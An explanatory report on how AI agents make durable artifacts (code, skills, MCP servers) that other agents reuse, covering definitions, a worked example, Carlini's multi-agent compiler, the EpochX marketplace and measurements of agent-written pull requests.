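# AI Agents Producing for Other Agents: Artifact Chains and How They Could Grow

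## What is a chain of machine-made artifacts?

An artifact chain is a sequence in which one AI agent makes something durable, such as a program or a set of written instructions, and another agent uses it to make something else. Programmers have built on each other's work for decades. AI agents now make and use some of these artifacts, sometimes with no person reading what passes between them. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and whether the agents benefit, and they disagree about how far it could grow.

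### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model picks an action, a tool such as a web search carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. The model repeats this until it determines that the task is finished.

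An *artifact* is a durable digital product, such as code, a document, a dataset or a running service, that others can use after its maker has stopped. The early specification of A2A, a protocol through which one agent hands tasks to another, defines the word more narrowly as any output that an agent generates as the result of a task. The survey *Agentic Artifact Creation* covers 259 works on how agents make artifacts, all available by August 2026. Of these, 230 are systems that construct or revise a deliverable and 29 are benchmarks. A chain begins only when a second agent uses an artifact that the first one made.

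Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from programming. GitHub, a site that hosts code, likens a *repository* to a project's folder, which holds all the project's files, including documentation, and each file's history. A *commit* is one saved change to those files, with a record of who made it and when. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a repository that the project's collaborators accept ("merge") or reject. A *package* is a published unit of reusable code that other software installs, and a *registry* is a public or private catalogue where people and programs find packages. An *API* (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another.

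Two newer forms are made specifically for agents. An *MCP server* is a service that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. Under its specification, a server can supply functions for a model to execute, data for it to read, and ready-made prompts. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The folder can contain as little as one text file. Anthropic first built skills for its Claude models and then published the format as an open standard in December 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*.

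### Three conditions for a chain

Two agents' products form a chain only if the first agent's artifact outlasts the session that made it, the second agent can find it, and using it changes what the second agent produces.

The hardest requirement to check is that using an artifact changes the result. An agent can install a package and never call it, or load a page of instructions and do what it would have done anyway, and the download count rises in both cases. Showing that an artifact mattered requires comparing results on the same task with and without it.

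Agents that work together often just exchange messages, and a chat message usually doesn't count as an artifact. It sits in the recipient's context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and is normally no longer used after the session ends. The message may change what its recipient does, but nobody outside the conversation can build on it because it has no address where they could look it up.

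The A2A protocol treats messages and artifacts as separate objects, according to an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, with an artifact being what a task produced. An agent can answer a request with a message, which ends the interaction, or it can open a task, a tracked piece of work whose artifacts carry identifiers. In the worked example in A2A's *Life of a Task*, a client asks an agent for a picture of a sailboat, then refers back to that task and asks for the boat in red. The agent returns a new image with the same file name but its own identifier. Although an A2A artifact can be durable, an agent that took no part in the exchange may have no way to learn that it exists.

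Work can also lose information when agents pass it along in messages. Anthropic's engineers compare this to the game of telephone. They advise having each agent in a team save its output to external storage and send the coordinating agent only a reference to it, which avoids both losing information and copying long texts. A slide from a UT Austin course illustrates how a report with source links, measurements, qualifiers and open questions becomes a summary without the links or qualifiers, and then a summary of that summary with only the conclusion. The slide is a teaching example, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because each retelling is another chance to drop something. Agents that all read the original file don't have to rely on a retelling.

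A shared file can meet all three conditions, but not every file does. If the system deletes the file's folder at the end of the session, or if no other agent has a reason to look there, the file is no more an artifact than a message is. But a chat log becomes an artifact if someone saves it and makes it searchable.

### Four links: an invented example

Suppose a river authority publishes water levels every hour as an awkward block of text.

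A hydrologist asks an agent to chart one river. The agent writes a *parser*, a program that turns the authority's text into a clean table, and publishes it as a package in a public registry. Some weeks later a second agent, working for somebody else, finds the package and notices that it has no documentation. It writes a *guide* with a description of each function, a few examples, and a note that the levels are in centimetres. It submits the guide to the parser's repository as a pull request, and the maintainer merges it.

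A third agent, whose user often asks about floods, packages the earlier work as a *skill*. The skill contains a one-line description of when to use it, a script that calls the parser, and a sentence directing the reader to the guide for units. A fourth agent, whose user wants flood alerts, finds the skill in a registry and uses it to build a *data service*. The service runs the skill's script every hour and answers requests for the latest level at any station. It has an ordinary API and also works as an MCP server, so a fifth agent could query it.

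The dependency graph has a point for each of the four artifacts and an arrow from each artifact to whatever it requires. Arrows run from the service to the skill, from the skill to the parser and the guide, and from the guide to the parser, since a guide to a parser is useless without it. The parser has no outgoing arrows. Anything an artifact requires is *upstream* of it, and anything that requires the artifact is *downstream*.

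A *direct dependency* is something an artifact itself requires, and a *transitive dependency* is something it needs only because another of its dependencies requires it. The service therefore has one direct dependency, the skill, which the fourth agent chose, and two transitive ones, the parser and the guide, which came with the skill. The *dependency amplification* is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones, here 2/1 = 2.

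The arrows represent different kinds of dependency. A line of code connects the skill to the parser, so if the parser were removed from the registry, a fresh installation would fail with an error. The skill is connected to the guide only by a sentence in English, so every program in the chain would still run if the guide were deleted. The programs would also run if "centimetres" were changed to "metres" in the guide, but the fourth agent might then label a river height of 250 centimetres as 250 metres.

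The official skill format does little to expose such links. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines six header fields for a skill's main file, none of which lists dependencies. It allows an optional free-text line for requirements, such as "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", and recommends that scripts be self-contained or clearly document what they need. Anyone counting dependencies among skills therefore has to find many of them in prose.

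### Two older ideas

The four agents in the river example never communicated directly, and nobody had alerts in mind when the hydrologist asked for a chart. Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959, from the Greek words for sting and work, to explain how termites rebuild a nest.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* recounts the puzzle of how an insect colony can look so well organised while each insect seems to pursue its own business. Some biologists treated the colony as a superorganism with laws of its own. Others, most notably the French biologist Étienne Rabaud, held that collective work was just individuals working side by side. Grassé proposed that the insects coordinate through the nest they are building. A half-built structure of a certain shape triggers a worker to add material,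 and the new shape triggers the next action by that worker or any other.

The same review describes a 1978 experiment by Smith on a solitary wasp, which shows how closely a builder's behavior can depend on the structure it is building. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and each finished stage triggers the next. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel. A round hole is also the stimulus that starts funnel building. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first.

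Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, generalised the idea beyond insects. Work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work. This does not require a plan, a controller or direct contact. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) divides this process into an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that connects traces to later actions. In the river example, the registries and the repository are the medium, the parser, guide and skill are traces, and the rule is the agents' tendency to look for existing work that fits the task. This rule is looser than the wasp's because an agent can read a guide, doubt it and go back to the code.

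Language model researchers have adopted the term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as one example an agent committing code that another reads and extends. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes groups of agents whose runs keep no memory beyond a shared board of problem reports and pull requests. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports experimental evidence that agents with access to a common writable store could coordinate through it, although nobody had told them to collaborate or even that others shared the store.

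The reuse of open-source packages is a closer precedent than the termite nest, since agents publish to registries that programmers built for their own use. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, is typical. According to npm's *About packages and modules*, every package published there must include a `package.json` file that describes it. The instructions in npm's *Contributing packages to the registry* include listing the package's dependencies in the same file. An installer reads that list, fetches the packages on it, reads their lists in turn, and continues until nothing is missing. GitHub graphs both what a repository depends on and what depends on it. Two developers can thus rely on each other's code for years without communicating, and the record of that reliance is exact enough for a program to follow.

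### What agents change

With agents, the maker and the user of an artifact can both be machines. Anthropic originally likened writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire, which assumes a person with expertise to hand over. But the same article advises users to have Claude record its own successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. A skill on a registry today could have come from a person, an agent or both. The format allows an author's name but has no field showing whether the author is a person or a machine, which makes machine-to-machine reuse harder to count.

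The other change is that the link between two artifacts can be ordinary language. In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) note that earlier systems often used natural language to produce code, which then ran. With a skill, the agent interprets the language itself at execution. That language has no formal grammar and is not guaranteed to run the same way twice. The result depends on the model, the tools, the permissions and the rest of the context window, so two agents could load the same river skill and build noticeably different services. Fan and Lan therefore distinguish strictly between the written skill and any one execution of it.

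A few lines of description can matter as much as code. Anthropic's engineers had an agent try a faulty Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to help other agents avoid the failures. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Anthropic does not say how many tasks that figure is based on, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate. It is a good illustration because one agent left behind a durable piece of text, other agents came across it in their normal work, and the new description was compared with the old one. The dependence on text is also a weakness. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

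### The closed-loop claim

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Agentic Web*, describing a coming phase of the internet in which agents do most of the navigating, producing and processing on people's behalf. They write that agents can generate workflows, tool descriptions and specialised datasets meant for other agents rather than human readers. In their account, such artifacts "enable closed-loop systems of generation and consumption", creating a self-sustaining cycle in which agents continuously create value for one another.

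This is a hypothesis, and the paper gives little evidence for it. Yang and colleagues call their projection of how the agentic web will develop a "forecasting-style analysis", and they switch between the present and future tenses when describing content that agents make for other agents. Their passage on closed loops includes no counts of artifacts or their reuse. A parallel passage about a "self-sustaining loop" cites two 2023 papers, but elsewhere Yang and colleagues cite both for a different point, that agents can use external tools and APIs. It is well established that models can use tools, but it does not follow that they use tools made by other agents, let alone that the process sustains itself.

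The river example is a chain rather than a loop because no later artifact leads to a change in an earlier one. It would become a loop if, for example, an agent that relied on the data service found a bulletin the parser had misread and sent a pull request to fix the parser. This could plausibly happen often. For the loop to be *self-sustaining*, agents' artifacts would also have to keep leading to new ones without people starting new chains. That depends on the *reproduction number*, the average number of new reusable artifacts that one artifact leads to. If it stays below one, each chain eventually dies out, however many chains people start.

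The paper also contains a tension. Yang and colleagues say that the end users of the agentic web remain human, with agents as the "mid users" in between. On this view, the purpose of the work is to produce the hydrologist's chart and the flood alerts, and whether machines could come to produce mainly for each other is a separate economic question. A very large number of packages and pull requests by agents would not settle even the more modest version of the claim, because other agents may never have used any of them.

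## How does one agent's output become another agent's input?

In the river example, an agent wrote a parser to draw one chart, and the parser ended up in a flood-alert service. An artifact reused this way goes through seven stages: making, packaging, publishing, discovery, loading, execution and feedback. Some information is lost at each stage, and the person or agent in charge often changes.

### From making to feedback

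The agent that wrote the parser probably tried several patterns on the river bulletins before one worked. The saved file holds only that one, and the rest is lost when the session ends unless the agent writes it down. Users choose the task but usually leave the agent to decide what to record. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product, and argues that knowledge an agent can't reach while it runs might as well not exist. The team therefore keeps the agents' plans for complex work in the repository, with logs of progress and decisions.

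Packaging turns working files into something others can install. The maker chooses the files and writes the name and description, within the format's limits. The package often leaves out things the files depended on, such as a login or a particular version of another program. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in scientific computing, where scripts may run on only one computing cluster. The paper's platform repackages such tools with defined inputs and outputs, a reproducible way to run them, and a record of each run.

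Publishing an artifact puts a copy where others can reach it. A shared repository accepts an artifact when a maintainer approves it or it passes an automatic test, while in an open registry the publisher mostly decides alone. A registry entry can contain much less information than the artifact itself. The official MCP registry limits a server's description to 100 characters, as Bharti (2026) notes in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in that registry and found that none contained tool definitions, because the format has no place for them.

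An agent looking for a tool therefore chooses largely by name and short description. For instance, *MCP Best Practices*, a listing in the open skill registry ClawHub, lists many occasions for using the skill and gives a one-line command to install it. Sometimes a person narrows the choice first. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company keeps nearly 500 tools on one internal MCP server, but its engineers configure each agent to request only the few that suit its work.

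Whatever the agent finds must then share the limited space in its context window with the task. Lopopolo's team first tried one big instruction file, but it left too little room for the task and the code, and it quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and the agent decides which of them to open. At Stripe, the *harness*, the software that runs the agent's loop, handles part of this selection by attaching rule files when an agent enters the folder they cover. If an agent doesn't open the river guide, it won't know that the levels are in centimetres.

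During execution, the agent follows the text or runs the code. If it runs a script, it may see only the output, such as a table of water levels, and not the assumptions behind it. The agent usually decides what to do next, within its permissions. Stripe fixes some of these decisions in advance by having ordinary code run the style checks and submit the changes, so the model works only on the steps in between.

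Feedback is the stage most likely to fail. An agent that finds the parser misreading a bulletin can work around the problem in its own code, but the parser stays wrong for everyone else. Improvements tend to stay where someone made them, which Zhang and colleagues list among the main obstacles to agents in science. A fix reaches other users only if the user who found the fault reports it and whoever controls the original accepts the change.

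### Skills, packages and servers

A skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. When an agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window. Each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent reads the whole file, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, only if it judges from the description that the skill fits the task. It opens any further files only as it needs them. With 50 skills installed, the agent starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions instead of up to 250,000 tokens of instructions.

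Anthropic gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files. When asked to fill in a form, Claude reads `SKILL.md` and follows its pointer to a second file about forms. It can then run a Python script that extracts the form's fields, without loading the script or the PDF into its context window.

An agent decides from a skill's description whether to read the rest, so a poor description can leave the instructions unread. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." The official validator checks a skill's header and naming, but not whether its instructions work.

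A code package has a *declared interface*, a set of named functions with the inputs each accepts and the outputs it returns. If a program calls a missing function, it fails, usually with an error that points to the cause. A skill's instructions have no such interface, since the specification doesn't restrict their format. A developer can also *pin* a package, so that the installer always fetches the same release, but the interface may change in the next release. Kraishan cites research on Maven, a registry for Java code, which found that releases broke interfaces regardless of whether their version numbers indicated a breaking change.

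An MCP server can run on the user's machine from an ordinary package, or on the publisher's own computers. If it runs remotely, the user has no copy to pin, and the publisher can change the service when other agents already depend on it. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* shows how a running server can rewrite a tool's description or disable the tool with a single line of code, and how it notifies clients each time. In the version of the protocol released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients receive these notices only if they opt in. Tool lists now have a lifetime, which is how long clients can reuse a saved copy.

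Such changes are common but concentrated in a minority of servers. Kraishan's census covered 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% had done so silently (the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not), and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Many silent changes are probably harmless, since a better-worded description counts as one. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and found that three-quarters of entries never changed. The two results are compatible, because the servers that changed in Kraishan's census make up only about 21% of the whole registry.

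Since the registry doesn't record tools, both studies could miss changes in what a server actually does. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the release histories of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or gone by the latest version. Even an unchanged version number is weak reassurance. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed identical requests to 16 servers for up to 77 days, and seven tools gave different answers although no server's recorded version had changed. (A river service ought to return new numbers every hour, so a different answer isn't necessarily a fault.)

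These changes also make agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues had language models make realistic changes to 123 servers and tested agents on the same tasks before and after. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing tools that a task didn't need had almost no effect, but adding or modifying tools lowered scores substantially.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

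The stages are easiest to follow when all the agents work in one repository. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it in the language Rust. The goal was for it to compile Linux, whose core, or *kernel*, is written in C.

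Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the shared repository. When a session ended, a loop started a new one in a fresh container, with no memory of the previous session. A few agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. Nobody assigned tasks to the rest, and the agents had no channel for messaging each other. Most agents picked whatever next problem seemed most obvious.

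To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by saving a small text file, or *lock file*, such as `parse_if_statement.txt` in a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, submitted its own and deleted the lock file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

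Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' surroundings. He instructed them to keep detailed README files and progress notes for later sessions, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details to a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a simple search would find them. Because the agents couldn't judge time and would run tests for hours, a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent got the same sample on every run, which made new failures easy to spot, and the samples varied between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

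The locks worked as long as there were many separate problems. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different set.

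Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written. The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

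The compiler also had serious gaps. On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes for this piece, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so GCC was used to compile it instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, still had bugs. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler's programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with none. It also failed to build some projects.

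The most telling problem for a chain was that new work kept breaking old features. Late in the project, Carlini added automatic checks meant to block any change that broke existing code. These helped the agents test their work, but Carlini still reports that new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features as the compiler neared the limit of the model's abilities.

Agents can sustain a long chain inside one repository, because every session started with no memory and continued from files that earlier sessions left. Carlini didn't run a version without the notes or the locks, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The chain also relied heavily on human work, including existing test suites and correct answers from GCC.

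### EpochX: a market designed for chains

Carlini's agents shared a goal, a repository and a funder. *EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace where strangers could build on each other's work without sharing any of these. People and agents can both post and claim tasks, and each finished task is meant to produce something reusable.

The core of the design is a set of validated assets, K. Each task produces a set of candidates, C, which can include new skills, workflows, logs and notes on what worked or failed. An admission test then decides which of them to keep. It may involve a trial run in an isolated environment, test cases, structural checks and review. If V(k) = 1 means that candidate k passes, the rule is

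K ← K ∪ {k ∈ C : V(k) = 1}.

So a solver who adapts an old skill just to finish a job also creates a new shared skill, if the adapted version passes. The platform links each new asset to the older ones used to make it. These links form a dependency graph like the one for the river example, except that the arrows run from older assets to newer ones.

The rule can add assets but not remove them. Wang and colleagues expect poor assets to lose users over time, but they don't say how the platform would retire a skill that passed its test and later stopped working. MCP servers change often, so such a market would need a rule for retiring broken skills.

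Payment is in *credits*. A requester locks up a bounty when posting a task, and the platform pays it out only if the requester accepts the result. The solver can hand parts of the task to others, as long as the smaller bounties add up to no more than the original. The maker of a skill also earns a reward each time a validated run uses it, and the amount can vary from one use to the next. If each use earned half a credit, a skill would need 100 uses to earn as much as a 50-credit bounty. The paper sets no values for these rewards, although they determine whether packaging a by-product is worth the effort.

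EpochX has handled real tasks, but the evidence so far is two examples and a scenario. In one example, the requester wanted two promotional videos for the platform. The solver adapted a video skill from the marketplace into a new skill, delivered the videos and received 50 credits. One shared skill thus led to another, but Wang and colleagues report no later use of the new skill and don't say whether the solver was a person or an agent.

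In the other example, the requester rejected the first draft of an academic paper about Japan's trade union federation. The solver then used more research and charting skills from the platform, and the requester accepted a version of about 12,000 words. The third case, in which agents plan a household move and people carry it out, seems to illustrate what the platform could do. Wang and colleagues give no figures for how many assets passed the admission test, how often anyone reused them, or whether reuse saved money. They call their evidence "case-based" and leave large-scale evaluation to future work.

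### One repository, one company, or everyone

A company's automated software production, which programmers often call a *software factory*, falls between Carlini's repository and an open registry. Shrivu's *Designing Software for Software Factories* defines a software factory as an AI-driven system and the organisation around it, which together design, build, test and deploy software.

| | One team's repository | A company's software factory | An open registry |
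|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add an artifact | Any agent on the team | Agents and staff, usually after review | Anyone |
| How another agent finds it | By reading the files | Through rule files, links or an internal tool server | By searching names and descriptions |
| How a fix gets back | Any agent edits the original | An agent or employee edits the original | The publisher accepts it, or the user keeps a private copy |

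Chains within a company can be short. *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, from the security company Abnormal, follows one bug through the company's factory. A support engineer filed the bug at 08:48. By 09:02 an agent had researched it and posted three possible fixes, and at 12:29 the agent attached a plan. A coding agent carried out the plan in under eight minutes. Two engineers approved the change, which merged at 13:35 without anyone editing the code. The research note, the plan and the code were each a durable artifact that fed the next step. Abnormal chose this example, and it may well be one of the smoother ones. The factory has researched more than 18,000 bug reports but merged only about 360 changes since April, partly because only some teams use it to write code.

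Companies differ in how closely people check agents' work. At Stripe, more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests merge each week, and staff review all of them. If a change still fails the full test suite after a second attempt, it goes back to a person. On Lopopolo's team, agents do most of the reviewing, and human review is optional. Even a required human approval can be cursory. In *We have a Slopware Factory*, an employee of the software company Sentry recounts approving an agent's change after barely looking at the code. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the employee's time.

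Feedback works best inside a company, because the same organisation controls both ends of the chain. At Abnormal, teams keep short context files that agents load from the main repository, so an edit reaches the next run within 15 minutes. Lopopolo's team has an agent that looks for outdated documentation and submits corrections. The team's agents also copied poor patterns they found in the repository, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They eventually wrote their standards into the repository and set agents to find and fix violations.

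Users of an open registry have much less control. Someone who finds a fault in a stranger's skill can edit a private copy, but the next user will still install the faulty original unless the publisher accepts the fix. Lopopolo's team also sometimes avoids outside code because working around a public package whose behaviour the agents couldn't inspect could take more work than rewriting the part they needed. For example, the agents wrote their own code to limit how many operations run at once, with tests covering all of it, instead of installing a package.

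## How much do agents already produce, and how much of it do other agents use?

Agents already write code on a very large scale. It is much harder to say how much of it other agents use, because most published figures count artifacts when an agent makes them and don't cover their later use.

### GitHub's count

GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, according to its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). In March, 17% of pull requests started with an agent's first draft. By September the share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests in one month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That is about six times the number of agent-drafted pull requests in March.

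The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts a pull request if a detectable agent wrote the first draft, and treats the result as a minimum. A person may have rewritten the draft afterwards. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, GitHub leaves out spam, its own staff and any accounts it can identify as bots. Its totals generally include both public and private repositories. GitHub presumably recognises agents by traces such as a commit line that names the agent, and it may have internal records that outsiders lack.

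These figures imply roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. If so, pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. New developers account for some of that increase, since more than 10 million joined GitHub in the past year in the United States alone. Some of it is probably agents' work that GitHub didn't detect.

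Commits are a worse guide to output, because agents differ in how often they save. Replit's agent makes a commit after every prompt, while GitHub's Copilot agent makes about two per pull request, according to Amplifying's *Methodology*. (Amplifying is a company that tracks coding agents.)

### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers have to rely on the public traces agents leave. Some agents work through their own GitHub accounts, and others add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author. An agent may also leave a configuration file in the repository, or metadata from the service that ran it. Looking only for bot accounts misses most agent contributions. *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) describes a census by Khosravani and Mockus of more than 180 million repositories. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026) reports the census's main result, that traditional bot detection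 undercounted agents' contributions by a factor of 30.

Even a careful search finds only part of agents' work. Outsiders can't see private repositories, and developers can turn off the marks that identify an agent's work or lose them by accident when they squash a pull request's commits into one. Of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks, 12 leave no public trace it can count.

Independent counts therefore tend to be lower than GitHub's, but they also differ from one another. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* page showed agents' marks on 32.5% of sampled public pull requests in late September, when GitHub's figure for the month was 40%. Amplifying put the share at 21% by the end of October. However, its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives 30.1% for the whole of October, based on a count of public pull requests in 32 programming languages, and 17.8% for a sample of 1,990 in late November.

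These numbers don't establish that agents' work collapsed. Amplifying's weekly count for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was higher in late November than in late October. The samples take the most recent pull requests at a given moment, so a burst of activity from elsewhere could lower the share. Traces also stop working. Google's agent Jules appears to drop from about 27,000 pull requests a week to nine within a month, but a lost signal seems a much likelier cause than everyone abandoning the product.

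How bots are counted explains little of the gap with GitHub's figure. Bots that propose routine version updates made up another 7.4% of the November sample, and removing them would raise the agents' share only from 17.8% to 19.2%. Private repositories and better detection could easily account for the roughly eight-point gap between the two September figures. But the agents' shares are surprisingly low in GitHub's own breakdown of public repositories by industry. Construction had the highest share of agent-created pull requests, at about 9%, though that sample includes repositories created as far back as 2022, when coding agents barely existed.

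A tracker's detection method can affect its results more than any of this. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, which tracks pull requests created since May 2025, attributes 5–10% of all public pull requests to agents. It counts about 2.1 million from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 17,009 from Claude Code. But AgentPack, a dataset of agents' edits from April to October 2025 that Amplifying uses as an outside check, contains more edits from Claude Code (1.07 million) than from Codex (670,000). LogicStar looks for pull requests that autonomous agents wrote, so it probably misses most of those that developers open themselves after working with an agent.

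In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) instead counted projects that use agents. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22–29% had adopted one by February 2026, and 32–38% by the end of May. A single file or commit can be enough to count a project as an adopter, so these numbers show how widely agents have spread but are a poor measure of how much they write.

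| Count | What it covers | Date | Share with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests, public and private | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests | Late September 2026 | 32.5% |
| Amplifying | Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| LogicStar | Public pull requests by autonomous agents | Undated (tracking began in May 2025) | 5–10% |
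| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | End of May 2026 | 32–38% |

GitHub's figure is the best available for the whole platform, since only GitHub can see all of it. For public work, the autumn data seem to put the share between a fifth and a third.

### Code that other software relies on

Many of these pull requests go to projects that nobody else will install. For artifact chains, it matters more whether agents' code gets into packages that other software depends on.

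RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined about 24,000 commits to 15 important open-source projects in the first half of 2026 and found AI marks on less than 1%. A wider count, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), covered 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in 16 registries and found AI marks on 4.13% of commits over the same six months.

The two results differ mostly because they cover different projects. Applying the wider count's broader set of signals to RedMonk's 15 projects raised their share only from 0.54% to 1.05%. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects written in C, while the larger set includes many newer repositories run by companies. In the larger set, ten repositories account for 41% of the marked commits, and four-fifths of the active repositories had none all year.

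The monthly share in these packages rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but nearly all of the rise came before April. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) puts AI tools at about 5% of all public GitHub commits in mid-March, roughly level with the package share that month. The package share then stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% through July, even though activity across GitHub jumped in June. New repositories have supplied about 55% of GitHub's commits since then. Much of the recent boom may therefore be in young projects that few others depend on yet, although a package count that ends in July can't confirm this.

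These packages are the closest the data comes to a measure of reuse. When an agent's commit enters one of them, the code reaches everyone who installs the next release. The count doesn't show which of those users are agents.

### Databases that last for seconds

Agents created 80% of new databases on Neon, a database service that Databricks owns, in October 2025, up from 0.1% in October 2023, according to SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026*. They also created 97% of *branches*, which developers use as separate environments for building and testing. Databricks bases such figures in its *State of AI Agents* (2026) on its own customers' activity. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) notes that the results can't be statistically generalized to all businesses.

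The Neon numbers show that agents can routinely set up infrastructure with little need for a person. But they cover only one service, and they count a database made for a single test the same as one a company runs on. The 80% of new databases created by agents could account for a small share of stored data or everyday queries.

Many of these databases see very little use. Databricks' *how agentic software development will change databases* reports that for about half of agentic applications, the database's computing lifetime is under 10 seconds. Neon's parent stores data separately from the machines that process it, so the data can survive after the processing stops. But a database that an agent creates for a test and then abandons is not a link in a chain, because it leaves nothing for another agent to find after the session. If the river service kept its hourly levels in a database that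 other agents queried, that database would be a link. Both databases would count equally in Neon's figure.

Counts of skills and MCP servers have a similar weakness. The official MCP registry's rapid growth is weak evidence of use, because publishing a server takes little effort and a registry can fill up with servers that no agent calls. The size of a skill catalogue likewise reflects how many people and agents have published, but not how often agents load their skills.

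### Do other agents use any of it?

The clearest sign that agents use what other agents produce is in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which tell a coding agent how a project works. Robbes and colleagues note that agents sometimes write these files, and that the harness automatically loads them in later sessions. An agent can therefore begin work by reading what another agent wrote in an earlier session.

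Among the 5,682 repositories behind critical packages, the share with such a file rose from 0.07% in March 2025 to 6.21% in July 2026. But people write many of these files, and 125 of the 353 repositories with one had no marked commit in the past year, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent has ever read the files in those repositories. Most of the reuse also stays within one project, as with the progress notes that Carlini's agents left for each other.

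Agents read other agents' code when they review it. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* finds that AI now does most of the code review that bots do on GitHub. Some of the reviewed code must come from agents, but the figure doesn't show how much. Review is also a limited kind of use, because the reviewer may improve or stop the artifact but usually doesn't build a new one from it.

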